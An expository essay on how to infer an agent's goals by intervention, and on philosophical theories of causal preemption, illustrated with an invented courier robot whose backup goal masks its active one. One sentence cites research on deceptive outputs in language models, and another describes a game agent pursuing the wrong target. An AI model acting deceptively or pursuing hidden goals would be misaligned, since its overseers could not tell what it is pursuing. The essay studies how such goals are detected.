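# Preempted and backup goals in tests of what an agent is pursuing

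## Testing for a goal by changing what can happen

In the philosophy of action and in research on artificial agents, a goal is an outcome that guides what an agent does. An agent may be disposed to pursue several outcomes without pursuing them all at once. For example, a traveller running for the last train home may know of a hotel near the station but do nothing about it unless the train has gone. Getting home is the traveller's *active goal*, the outcome that currently guides what the agent does. Getting a hotel room is a *backup goal*, an outcome the agent is not pursuing now but would pursue if the active goal became unreachable.

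Nobody can see a goal directly, so people often test what an agent is pursuing by changing its situation and watching whether its behaviour changes. These tests work well on an agent with a single goal. If the agent also has a backup goal, the results can be misleading, because the backup may take over and produce the same behaviour the active goal produced.

### Why watching is not enough

In inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer from an agent's behaviour how much each state of the world is worth to that agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent in a small walled maze that takes the shortest path to a square marked x, wherever it starts. The simplest explanation is that x is worth a lot to the agent and the other squares nothing, but the agent could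 take exactly the same routes if a second square, y, were also worth something, though less than x. It would still head for x, passing through y whenever one of the shortest paths ran that way. However long we watched the agent in that maze, we couldn't tell which explanation was right.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that infinitely many reward functions fit the behaviour in any single task. Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the common models of how rewards lead to behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

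Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in every possible maze. The ambiguity about x and y is different, because the two explanations predict the same behaviour in the maze the observer watched but different behaviour in some other maze. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. The observer can resolve it by moving the walls. The agent's routes in a second maze show that y is worth something, and its routes in a third show that it prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who could rearrange the environment at will could recover all the rewards in a number of experiments that grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Watching a single maze works poorly by comparison. In their simulations on ten-by-ten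 grids, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, even the best of 1,300 single-maze methods got some square wrong by more than 5 points.

These results assume an agent that always picks its best option. Without this assumption, even a long series of experiments may not identify the agent's goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that this is because an observer can explain any behaviour by odd preferences or by odd planning. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adds that an observer can only partly predict from past behaviour what even an optimal agent will do in a new setting, because the observer does not know how the agent believes the world works. A tester therefore has to assume something about the agent, usually that it understands its situation and does what best serves its goals.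 This assumption is fair in simple cases.

One could also stop looking for the real goal and settle for prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes roughly this, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Its measure compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing. A mouse choosing between left and right scores 0.19 if it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, 0.69 (the maximum with two options) if it always does, and 0 if it moves at random. The measure is a good way to tell how strongly behaviour points at a given outcome, but it is less help in choosing between outcomes that coincide. If a crust of bread always lay beside the cheese, the mouse would score the same for both.

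The philosopher Donald Davidson distinguished a reason that would merely make sense of an action from the reason for which the agent acts, which has to be among the action's causes. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, whose deceptive answers may fit an objective of the model's own and fit equally well an objective that came entirely from outside. If a mouse heads for a place that has both bread and cheese, we can find out which one it is after by putting the bread on one side and the cheese on the other.

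### Interventions

Moving the bread is an *intervention*, a change made from outside to one part of a situation, leaving the rest to respond as it normally would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes such a change as "surgical". In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, each feature of the situation has an equation stating how its value depends on the other features. An intervention on a feature replaces its equation with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged.

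Setting a value in this way differs from observing it. A barometer falls before a storm because low pressure causes both. Someone who sees the needle fall can therefore infer that a storm is likely, but not if they pushed it down themselves.

Testing for goals by waiting for the right occasion has the same problem. Suppose Alice waters her plants each evening except when it rains. She may skip rainy evenings because the rain waters the plants, which would suggest that she wants them to grow, or she may just dislike getting wet. A neighbour could test this better by setting up a sprinkler on a dry evening, but that also takes care. The Encyclopedia's example of a careless intervention is giving a drug that does nothing to patients who then recover because of a placebo effect, so the experimenter's act causes the recovery without the drug having any effect. Similarly, if the sprinkler floods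 the garden path, Alice may stay in to protect her shoes.

Alice must also know about the sprinkler. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes interventions that an agent learns of before it decides how to act from those that come afterwards, when it can no longer adapt. If the sprinkler runs at night without Alice noticing, she will keep watering, and the neighbour will learn nothing from this about what she wants. Lack of ability can also mislead an observer. An agent that keeps failing to reach an outcome may want it but be unable to get it, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) begins with simple tests of competence.

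### Guaranteeing an outcome and blocking it

All these tests rely on the idea that an outcome is an agent's goal if changing whether the outcome can or will happen changes what the agent does. Kenton and colleagues use this idea to tell agents from things that are useful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would sit there unchanged if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

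Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use this idea to define intention. Roughly, someone who acts intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to whether the outcome happened. (The full definition is more complicated because it also covers people who want several things.) In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is to have lunch with Sibella. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could not affect whether Rufus died, but he would have planted it whether or not it affected Sibella. So he intended to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

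A bomb can fail to matter to Rufus in two quite different ways, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention both in passing. Rufus might be about to die of a heart attack anyway, or he might be wearing a bomb-proof vest. The heart attack makes his death certain and the vest puts it out of reach. Each corresponds to a test:

- The *guarantee test*: make an outcome certain whatever the agent does, and see whether the agent stops acting for it.
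- The *blocking test*: make an outcome unreachable whatever the agent does, and see whether behaviour changes.

The guarantee test and the example of Alice and her plants come from Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), *The Reasons that Agents Act*. If the plants were sure to grow anyway, Alice would no longer want to water them, so she waters them to make them grow. A numerical example shows why the blocking test gives the same answer. Suppose growing plants are worth 5 to Alice and the effort of an evening's watering subtracts 1. Ordinarily she gets 5 - 1 = 4 if she waters and 0 if she does not, so she waters. With a reliable sprinkler, she gets 4 if she waters and 5 if she does not. With poisoned soil in which nothing can grow, she gets -1 if she waters and 0 if she does not. She stops in both cases because watering still takes effort but no longer makes any difference to the plants.

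Both tests rely on watering being a burden to Alice. If it weren't, she would have nothing to gain by stopping under either test, and she might carry on out of habit. Kenton and colleagues face the same difficulty in their proofs, so they have to assume that agents do not switch between equally good options without a reason.

The two tests also agree about side effects. Ward and colleagues describe a man, Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob would not light the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. Blocking each outcome gives the same result, since he would not light the fire if the insurer refused to pay but would still light it if the car were fireproof.

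Ward and colleagues also apply the guarantee test to artificial agents. In the video game CoinRun, the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, so its behavior would have looked the same whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the trained agent, it still ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the run. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so by the same reasoning it had been pursuing the coin.

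Blocking an outcome makes it unreachable, whereas a much older test puts an obstacle in the way but leaves other routes open. James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook he finished in 1890, contrasts iron filings with Romeo. When a card covers a magnet, the filings press against the card forever, but when a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon finds a way over or round it. For James, the mark of a mind is that it pursues a fixed end by varying means. The evidence of a goal in his example is that Romeo still reaches Juliet, while in a blocking test it is that the agent gives up or does something else.

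### The courier

An invented case shows how a backup goal interferes with this. A robot has one parcel and can make one trip to deliver it, to either Ada or Ben. Delivering to Ada is worth 10. Delivering to Ben is worth 6 if Ada gets nothing, and adds nothing if Ada has already been served. Delivering to neither is worth 0, and any trip subtracts 1. The robot knows who is within reach before it sets out, and it chooses the option with the highest total value. Delivering to Ada is its active goal, and delivering to Ben is its backup goal.

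The case has two versions. In the *same-road version*, Ada and Ben both live to the north. In the *split-road version*, Ada lives to the north and Ben to the south, so the road the robot takes shows whom it is heading for. With nothing in the way, the robot goes north in both versions and delivers to Ada, for 10 - 1 = 9.

In the same-road version, suppose a tester can see which road the robot takes but not whose door it stops at. The tester suspects that the robot is going north to serve Ada and runs a blocking test: Ada is away, nobody can deliver anything to her, and the robot knows this. If the robot cared only about serving Ada, it would stay at home, since a trip would be worth -1 and staying 0. But it can still serve Ben by going north, which is worth 6 - 1 = 5, so it goes north as before.

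The robot took the parcel to Ada on every undisturbed trip, but a tester who relies on the difference-making idea will conclude that she never mattered. Removing her changed nothing the tester could see, and a robot built to serve only Ben would have looked the same before and after. A tester watching the two doors would have noticed the switch, so the mistake depends on a coarse view of the robot's behavior, but testers often have no better view. Philosophers of causation call a closely related problem preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced.

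The tester still has to work out how to establish that the robot goes north for Ada, given that it also goes north without her. The robot did nothing for Ben until Ada dropped out, so the tester must also decide whether serving him was one of its goals all along or became one only then.

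## Early and late preemption in theories of causation

The guarantee and blocking tests look for what makes a difference, which is also the most natural way to look for a cause, but this method can miss a cause that has a backup. If a child throws a stone and breaks a window, the throw usually makes a difference because the window would otherwise have stayed whole. But if a friend was ready to throw in case the child did not, the window would have broken either way. The child's throw then made no difference, although it clearly broke the window.

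Philosophers rarely disagree about what caused what in such simple cases, but they have struggled to find a general rule that gives the obvious answers. In fifty years they have produced several rules that work for some kinds of backup and fail for others.

### Dependence and chains of dependence

The philosopher David Lewis gave the difference-making idea its modern form in *Causation* (1973). He began with a relation between two separate events, c and e. Event e *causally depends* on event c if two things are true:

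- If c occurred, e would occur.
- If c did not occur, e would not occur.

When both events have actually happened, the first condition holds automatically, and the only question is whether e would have happened without c. Lewis considers the possible situations without c that otherwise differ least from what actually happened. If e does not happen in them, e depends on c. The events have to be separate because parts and wholes depend on each other without any causation. Writing "Larry", for example, requires writing "rr" but is not caused by it.

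Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. He defined a *causal chain* as a series of actual events in which each depends on the one before, and he counted c as a cause of e if a chain leads from c to e. The chain may have only one step, in which case e depends directly on c. Lewis used longer chains to handle preemption.

### The two assassins

A standard example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. When he appears, both take aim. A pulls her trigger, B sees this and holds his fire, and A's bullet kills the dictator.

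A's taking aim caused the death and B's did not, but the death depends on neither. If A had not taken aim, B would have fired. If B had not taken aim, A would have killed the dictator just the same. To find the difference between them, Lewis's theory looks at something in between, such as A's bullet halfway to its target:

1. The bullet's being in flight depends on A's taking aim. If she had not done so, B would have fired his own bullet, but hers would not have been in the air.
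2. The death depends on the bullet's being in flight. By the time the bullet is halfway there, B has already decided not to fire. If the bullet vanished at that point, nobody else would be shooting and the dictator would live.

So a chain runs from A's taking aim, through the bullet, to the death, but none runs from B's taking aim to the death, because B never fired.

The theory works here because there is a gap between the moment B gives up and the moment the dictator is hit, and the intermediate event can occur in that gap. A's pulling the trigger is too early, since B would have fired if A had not, and the dictator's collapse is too late, since B's bullet would also have made him collapse.

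One could object to the second step that bullets do not vanish in mid-air, so if A's bullet had not been there, it would have been because she never fired. In that case B would have fired, and the dictator would have died anyway. If this reasoning were sound, the death would not depend on the bullet and the chain would break.

Lewis rejects this reasoning, which philosophers call *backtracking* because it infers a change in an earlier event from a change in a later one. He thinks that when we suppose an event did not happen, we should leave the past as it was until just before that event, even if this takes a small miracle. In the example, A still fires, B still sees her and holds back, and the bullet is somehow not there.

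Lewis had reasons for ruling out backtracking that don't depend on the assassin example. If backtracking were allowed, we could argue that if the barometer had not fallen before a storm, the pressure would not have dropped and there would have been no storm, so the barometer's fall would count as a cause of the storm. Lewis replies that the pressure would have dropped anyway and the barometer would have been wrong. Reasoning about interventions also rules out backtracking.

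The rule is harder to justify. Lewis later tried to derive it from the fact that events leave many traces. Suppose a woman cracks an egg into a pan. Undoing this while keeping everything afterwards the same would seem to take a separate miracle for the shell in the bin, the egg on her fingers and her memory of cracking it. Adam Elga argued in 2000 that one small miracle would be enough, because the laws of physics allow all those traces to arise without any cracking, though this is extremely unlikely. Most later theories assume the direction from causes to effects instead of deriving it.

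Counting every chain as causation also creates a problem, because whatever causes a cause of something then causes that thing too. In an example by Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on unhurt. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to walk on, so on this view the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Most people find this absurd. Lewis accepted it, arguing that we resist only because boulders generally stop hikers, and that historians trace causes through such chains all the time. But an account of the assassins that did not need this defence would be better.

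### Suzy and Billy

Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, called cases like the assassins *early preemption*, because something cuts off the backup process before the main process is complete. He contrasted them with *late preemption*, in which the backup process is under way and stops short only because the effect has already occurred. His theory of chains cannot handle late preemption.

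The usual example is again Hall's. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's equally well-aimed rock flies through the space where the bottle stood a moment before. Only Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the bottle would have shattered without it.

Suppose we look for an intermediate event, as we did with the bullet. When Suzy's rock is a metre from her hand, its presence there depends on her throw. But the shattering does not depend on its presence there, because if it vanished, Billy's rock would still break the bottle. The same is true when Suzy's rock is halfway to the bottle, and when it is a centimetre from the glass. Nothing stops Billy's rock from breaking the bottle until the bottle shatters, so there is no interval, as there was with the assassins, in which the effect depends on an intermediate event.

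How far the backup has got determines whether a chain of dependence connects Suzy's throw to the shattering. Collins shows this in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* with another version of the story, in which Billy stands by with a rock and would throw it only if Suzy did not throw hers. Once Suzy's rock is in the air, Billy is no longer going to throw, so the shattering depends on her rock and the chain is complete.

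### Fragile events and quasi-dependence

Lewis had ignored late preemption for years because he thought it had an easy solution. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered slightly later, and perhaps in a slightly different way. If we count that as a different shattering, the actual shattering depended on her throw. This treats the shattering as a *fragile* event, one that could not have happened at another time or in another way.

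Sometimes this is clearly right. If nobody had hanged the outlaw Ned Kelly, he would still have died eventually, but he would have died a different death, so the hanging caused his actual death. But Billy's rock was only a moment behind Suzy's, and we do not usually think that a moment's delay turns one event into another. If a theatre postpones a performance because the singer has laryngitis, we can still speak of the same performance.

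Fragile events also have too many causes. In one of Lewis's examples, Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so the exact time and manner of his death depend on the dinner, which makes the dinner a cause. In another, eight soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner and a ninth, gentle soldier does not. If a death by eight bullets is a different event from a death by nine, the gentle soldier caused the death by not shooting. We could avoid these results by treating events as fragile only when there is a backup, but Lewis knew of no principled way to do this.

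L. A. Paul suggested a better version in 1998, in which we keep our ordinary view of events and ask whether, without the supposed cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Suzy's throw, unlike Billy's, made the shattering happen earlier. Lewis liked this idea but thought it arbitrary to count only causes that hasten an effect, so he extended it to any difference in time or manner, which made Boddie's dinner a cause again. Jonathan Bennett's example of a forest fire raises the same difficulty. Rain in December delays the fire from January to February, but few people would say that the rain caused the fire.

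There is some evidence that people do think about events in this detailed way. *A question of detail* (2021) proposes that everyday questions about causes are about specific events, just as they happened. People's choices of the actual cause in preemption cases matched their answers to "what if" questions about the specific event, and differed only when the "what if" question was less specific. This may explain why Suzy's throw seems so obviously the cause, but it doesn't explain how to avoid counting Boddie's dinner as a cause.

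In 1986 Lewis preferred another solution. If Billy is absent and Suzy throws exactly as before, her rock follows the same path and hits the bottle in the same way, but now the shattering depends on her throw. Lewis thought that the process itself and the laws of nature, not what happens to be nearby, should determine whether the process is causal. So if Suzy's throw causes the shattering when Billy is absent, it must also do so when he is present. Lewis said that in the original case the shattering *quasi-depends* on her throw, and he allowed quasi-dependence as a link in a causal chain.

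Comparing processes gives the right answer for Suzy and Billy, but it is difficult to say how much belongs to the process. Collins describes a voting machine whose light goes on as soon as it receives two matching votes. In one vote, Suzy and Billy press "yes" together and their friend Biff abstains. In another, Suzy presses "yes" while Billy and Biff press "no". Suzy does the same thing and the light goes on in both votes, but she helped to cause this only in the first. So we have to compare everything that contributed to the effect, not just Suzy's part, and this requires already knowing what the causes were.

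### The major and the sergeant

Lewis abandoned quasi-dependence in *Causation as Influence* (2000), mainly citing a kind of preemption that Jonathan Schaffer had discovered. In one example, a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They would have obeyed either officer alone, but when both give orders, they obey the higher-ranking one. So they advance because of the major's order, which *trumps* the sergeant's, and not because of the sergeant's.

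In all the earlier examples, something stopped the backup process. B did not fire, and Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Here, perhaps nothing stops the sergeant's order. Hearing the major might block it somewhere in each soldier's brain, which would make this an ordinary case of preemption, but Lewis thought we could not assume so. If nothing blocks the order, it leads to the advance by the same process as it would if the major were silent, so the rule of quasi-dependence wrongly counts it as a cause of the advance.

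In Lewis's new theory, causation depends on what would happen if the supposed cause were slightly different, as well as what would happen without it. He says that c *influences* e if a substantial range of small changes to c would change whether, when or how e happens. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference.

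Lewis uses Harry Frankfurt's story of a neuroscientist to show that the theory still needs chains. The neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way. She can read his brain and would take control if she saw that he was going to do anything else, but he does what she wants on his own, so she does nothing. No change in the initial state of Jones's brain would change his behaviour, because she would intervene. To count that state as a cause of his behaviour, Lewis has to trace a chain from it through a later event, one that occurs after she has decided not to interfere.

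The influence account has its own problems. If Billy had thrown much earlier, his rock would have broken the bottle, so his throw has some influence too. Lewis has to say this change is too large to count, while allowing similar changes to Suzy's throw. Boddie's dinner also influences his death, and the December rain influences the fire.

Some causes cannot vary. In one of Schaffer's stories, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Lewis can explain why Merlin is responsible, because a different spell from him would have had a different result. But Collins points out that this explanation is unavailable if Merlin knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon. He still turns the prince into a frog, but we have no small changes to his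 spell to consider. Schaffer (2001), in *Causation, Influence, and Effluence*, concludes that a cause need not influence its effect and that something can influence an effect without causing it. Merlin's single spell and Boddie's dinner are enough to support both points.

### Holding Billy's miss fixed

Most recent work describes such cases with equations of the kind Pearl uses for interventions, which together make up a *structural causal model*. For Suzy and Billy, each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Both children throw, so those two variables are 1. The other three equations are:

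- Suzy's hit = Suzy's throw
- Billy's hit = Billy's throw and no hit by Suzy
- Shattering = Suzy's hit or Billy's hit

If we set Suzy's throw to 0 and work through the equations, her rock does not hit the bottle, but Billy's does, and the bottle shatters. So the shattering still does not depend on Suzy's throw. But the model also lets us take away Suzy's throw while holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed. In that case neither rock hits the bottle, and it stays whole.

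| | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle shatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No throw by Suzy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No throw by Suzy, Billy's miss held fixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No throw by Billy, Suzy's hit held fixed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward all proposed versions of this test in the early 2000s. Halpern's modified definition, from 2015, is the simplest to state. Something is a cause of an effect if it meets three conditions:

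- The cause and the effect both actually happened.
- For some choice of other variables (possibly none), if we hold them at their actual values and change the cause, the effect does not happen.
- No smaller part of the cause meets the second condition by itself.

Suzy's throw passes the test when we hold fixed that Billy's rock misses, because the bottle would then not shatter without her throw. Billy's throw fails whatever we hold fixed, because without it Suzy still throws, her rock still hits and the bottle still shatters.

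The definition also handles the assassins without chains. B fires only if A does not, and the dictator dies if either fires. If we take away A's shot but hold fixed the fact that B did not fire, the dictator lives. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, gives the same analysis of a poisoner whose accomplice would have poisoned the coffee if the poisoner had not.

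As Collins notes, we have to imagine a very odd situation in Suzy and Billy's case. Billy's rock flies straight at a bottle that is still standing and somehow fails to hit it. But Lewis's vanishing bullet was no less strange, and both miracles serve to separate one process from another.

A more serious difficulty is that the answer depends on which variables we include. Suppose we leave out the hits and say only that the bottle shatters if either child throws. Then there is no miss to hold fixed, and the model is the same as for *overdetermination*, in which two causes are each sufficient for the effect and neither preempts the other, as when both rocks hit the bottle at once. To get the right answer, we must already know that Suzy's hit prevented Billy's. Someone who saw the throws and the broken glass but not the hits could not apply the test, just as a tester who sees only the road cannot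 tell which door the courier went to.

### When the equations are not enough

Overdetermination is a less clear case. Lewis had no firm opinion about whether each of two simultaneous hits is a cause, so he did not use such cases to test his theory. Under Halpern's modified definition, neither throw is a cause by itself, because the bottle would still shatter if one throw were removed and the other held fixed. The two throws together are a cause, and each is part of that cause.

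Halpern's definition gives a result that seems wrong in an example by Eric Hiddleston that Hitchcock discusses. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who does not know this, adds an antidote, and the man drinks the coffee and survives. He survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true. This has the same form as a case where a bottle shatters if Suzy's rock or Billy's hits it, and both do. The definition therefore makes the antidote part of a cause of the man's survival, though he was never in danger.

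Any definition based only on the equations must treat these two cases alike. To distinguish them, Hitchcock adds information about which values are *defaults*, roughly the states expected when nothing special happens, and which are *deviant*. Not poisoning coffee and staying alive are both defaults. He calls a set of variables self-contained if none of them takes a deviant value when the variables it depends on within the set all have their default values. He argues that in a self-contained set, people's judgements about causes follow simple dependence. The antidote and the man's survival form such a set, and his survival does not depend on the antidote, so the antidote is not a cause.

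Backups violate this condition because if the poisoner does nothing, which is the default, the accomplice poisons the coffee, which is deviant. Simple dependence is then no longer a reliable guide to causation, so Hitchcock uses the method of holding things fixed.

He also gives an example in which that method seems to go wrong even though there is no backup. An assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts an antidote in a man's coffee. The assistant's friend then adds poison, only because the antidote is there, and the man survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the man dies, so by Halpern's definition the antidote caused his survival. Many people disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison, though Hitchcock reports that some accept the result and others have no clear opinion. The set of variables is self-contained and the man's survival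 does not depend on the antidote, so Hitchcock's rule gives the majority's answer.

His solution works for these examples, but it makes causation depend on what we regard as normal. What counts as normal is usually easy to settle for rocks and coffee, but it would be harder to settle in a system where something is always happening and no state is obviously the inactive one.

### Dependence in a simpler model

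All these methods ignore the backup in some way. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) asks why we should care what would have happened without the backup when it was really there. Beckers proposes that we should care because we are often unsure of our models. A model may be only the simplest one that fits our observations and experiments, and a model with fewer connections, which allows more possible results, may still be worth considering. On this view, c is a cause of e if e depends on c in a suitable simplification of the model.

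An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's equation contains the first. We simplify a model by removing arrows, and Beckers sets three conditions for removing one. The removal must leave at least one variable with no path to some variable it could previously reach. It must preserve every dependence that held in the actual case. And it must create as little new dependence as possible for the arrows that remain.

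In Suzy and Billy's case, we can remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the shattering. Under the new equation, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. So if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have stayed whole, which for Beckers is enough to make her throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no path now leads from it to the shattering. Removing the arrow from Suzy's hit to the shattering instead would not make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's hit would still have a path to the shattering through Billy's hit, and the first condition would not be met.

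Beckers's method avoids the scenario in which the rock miraculously misses by replacing a definite claim about that strange situation with a weaker claim about what might have happened. But it still starts from a model that includes the two hits, so it does not help someone who cannot tell whether Suzy's rock or Billy's arrived first.

### A defence of simple dependence

Northcott (2021), in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, defends the simple view that a cause is just something on which the effect depends. Nearly everyone else in this debate assumes that preemption refutes this view. Northcott points out that scientists run controlled experiments to find out what makes a difference, and that knowing this allows us to change things. Northcott therefore thinks we should keep the simple view if we can, and explain away the judgements that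 conflict with it.

The argument rests on a survey in which people read short stories and rated their agreement that one event caused, enabled or prevented another, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). About 40 people rated each story. All five stories below have a backup that would have produced the same outcome:

| Story | Backup | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A meteorite shatters a window | Another meteorite just behind it | 2.24 |
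| A hotel guest returns an unused drinks coupon, which the receptionist gives to a new guest | A stack of other coupons | 5.59 |
| A fielder catches a baseball flying towards the moon; did this prevent it from reaching the moon? | Gravity | 5.80 |
| A small country attacks a large one, starting a war | The large country was about to invade | 5.02 |
| Thunder ends a football match early and the player who is far ahead wins | He would soon have won anyway | 4.62 |

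People agreed that the meteorite was a cause, but in the other four stories they tended to deny that the event that came first was one. Northcott argues that the stories have the same structure, so no existing theory of causation can accept all five judgements, and some must be explained away. Northcott suggests that the judgement about the meteorite is the mistaken one. Effects rarely have a backup, so we learn to call something a cause if it would normally produce the effect, and we keep doing so when there is a backup. We notice the mistake only when a story makes it obvious that the outcome would have happened anyway.

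The survey shows that philosophers have relied on too narrow a range of examples, but the wording may account for some of the difference. The coupon story asked whether returning the coupon "enabled" the new guest to get a drink, and the baseball story asked about preventing something. In Northcott's experiments, switching between causing and preventing moved the ratings by almost 2.5 points. The stories about the war and the football match asked about causing, and their ratings were closer to the neutral score of 4, though still significantly above it. Northcott also grants that the results alone do not show which judgements are the illusions. The case for treating the judgement about the meteorite as an illusion rests on how useful the simple view is in science.

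On this view, if one vandal's brick breaks a window just before another vandal's brick would have, the first brick did not cause the window to break. Northcott replies that the first vandal may still be to blame, because blame also depends on things like intentions and risk. But whatever we decide to call a cause, only the first brick went through the glass. If we reserve "cause" for things that make a difference, we will need another word for what the first brick did. The same is true of a goal that guides an action when a backup goal would have led to the same action.

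## How one goal can preempt another inside an agent

We can apply preemption to goals by treating an agent's goal as the cause of its action, much as Davidson treated reasons as causes. The courier's goal of delivering to Ada causes it to go north, just as Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break. In both cases, something else would have produced the same result if that cause had been absent.

A goal is hard to treat as a cause because an agent can have one for years without acting on it. The traveller wants to get home all day but runs only when the train is about to leave. We therefore treat the goal being active as the cause, since this starts and stops at particular times, as a throw does.

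The description of the courier specifies which option the robot chooses, but not how it arrives at the choice or how one goal keeps the other inactive. An engineer could build the robot to work like the assassins, like Suzy and Billy, or like the major and the sergeant.

### A backup that never starts

The simplest courier works down a list. It looks up Ada first, and if it believes she is within reach, it plans a trip to her and never gets as far as Ben. This is early preemption, because the active goal keeps the backup out of planning altogether. If we call the two goals the Ada goal and the Ben goal, the equations for the same-road version are:

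- Ada goal active = Ada reachable
- Ben goal active = Ben reachable and Ada goal not active
- Trip north = Ada goal active or Ben goal active

"Reachable" here means the robot believes the person is within reach. On an undisturbed trip, both people are reachable, only the Ada goal is active, and the robot goes north. If a tester blocks Ada, the Ben goal becomes active and the robot still goes north, which is why the blocking test did not detect the Ada goal.

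To apply Halpern's modified definition, we hold the Ben goal inactive, as it was on the undisturbed trip, and then block Ada. Now nothing sends the robot north, so it stays at home.

| | Ada reachable | Ben reachable | Ada goal active | Ben goal active | Trip north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ada blocked | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ada blocked, Ben goal held inactive | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
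| Ben blocked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This makes the Ada goal count as a cause of the trip again. The fact that Ben is reachable is not a cause, because whatever we hold fixed, the robot would still go north for the Ada goal if he were unreachable.

Holding the Ben goal inactive is easy to describe, but a tester would have to disable that goal inside the robot while leaving the robot aware that Ben is at home and worth a trip. It is simpler to make Ben unreachable too, and the robot then also stays at home. This is strictly a different test, because Ben was reachable on the undisturbed trip, so the tester is changing a fact instead of holding one fixed. The two tests agree only if Ben's being reachable affects the trip only by letting the Ben goal become active.

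That may not be true of people. *On the Use and Usefulness of Backup Plans*, an article in psychology, argues that preparing another way to reach a goal changes how a person pursues it, even if they never use the alternative. The backup plan can act as a safety net, or it can make the person less willing to persist with their first choice. The article is about alternative means, but an alternative outcome could plausibly have the same effect. If the traveller learned that every hotel was full, she might run faster for the train, even though getting a hotel room had never been her active goal.

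### Why an agent might work this way

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out a formal theory of intention as a specification for artificial agents and an approximate account of human action. One requirement it takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman is that existing intentions act as a filter on new ones, which must not conflict with them. The courier has only one parcel, so once it intends to give the parcel to Ada, the filter rules out an intention to give it to Ben.

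The filter is weaker than early preemption, because it stops the agent from adopting a conflicting intention but not from thinking about one. A robot could respect it and still work out a route to Ben. Some evidence from psychology suggests that, in people, an active goal also affects what comes to mind. Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski (2002), in *Forgetting All Else*, reported six studies of what they called *goal shielding*. Reminding participants of a goal they were committed to made their other goals less accessible, so they were slower to recognise words related to those other goals. The effect was stronger when participants were more committed to the first goal and when the other goals served the same broader purpose, but weaker when the other goals helped to achieve the first.

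The result about shared purposes is the most relevant because a backup goal often serves the same purpose as the first goal. Home and a hotel room both give the traveller somewhere to sleep, so running for the train may stop her thinking of the hotel. But being slower to recognise a word is very different from leaving a goal out of planning, and it does not show what a person would do if the first goal became unreachable.

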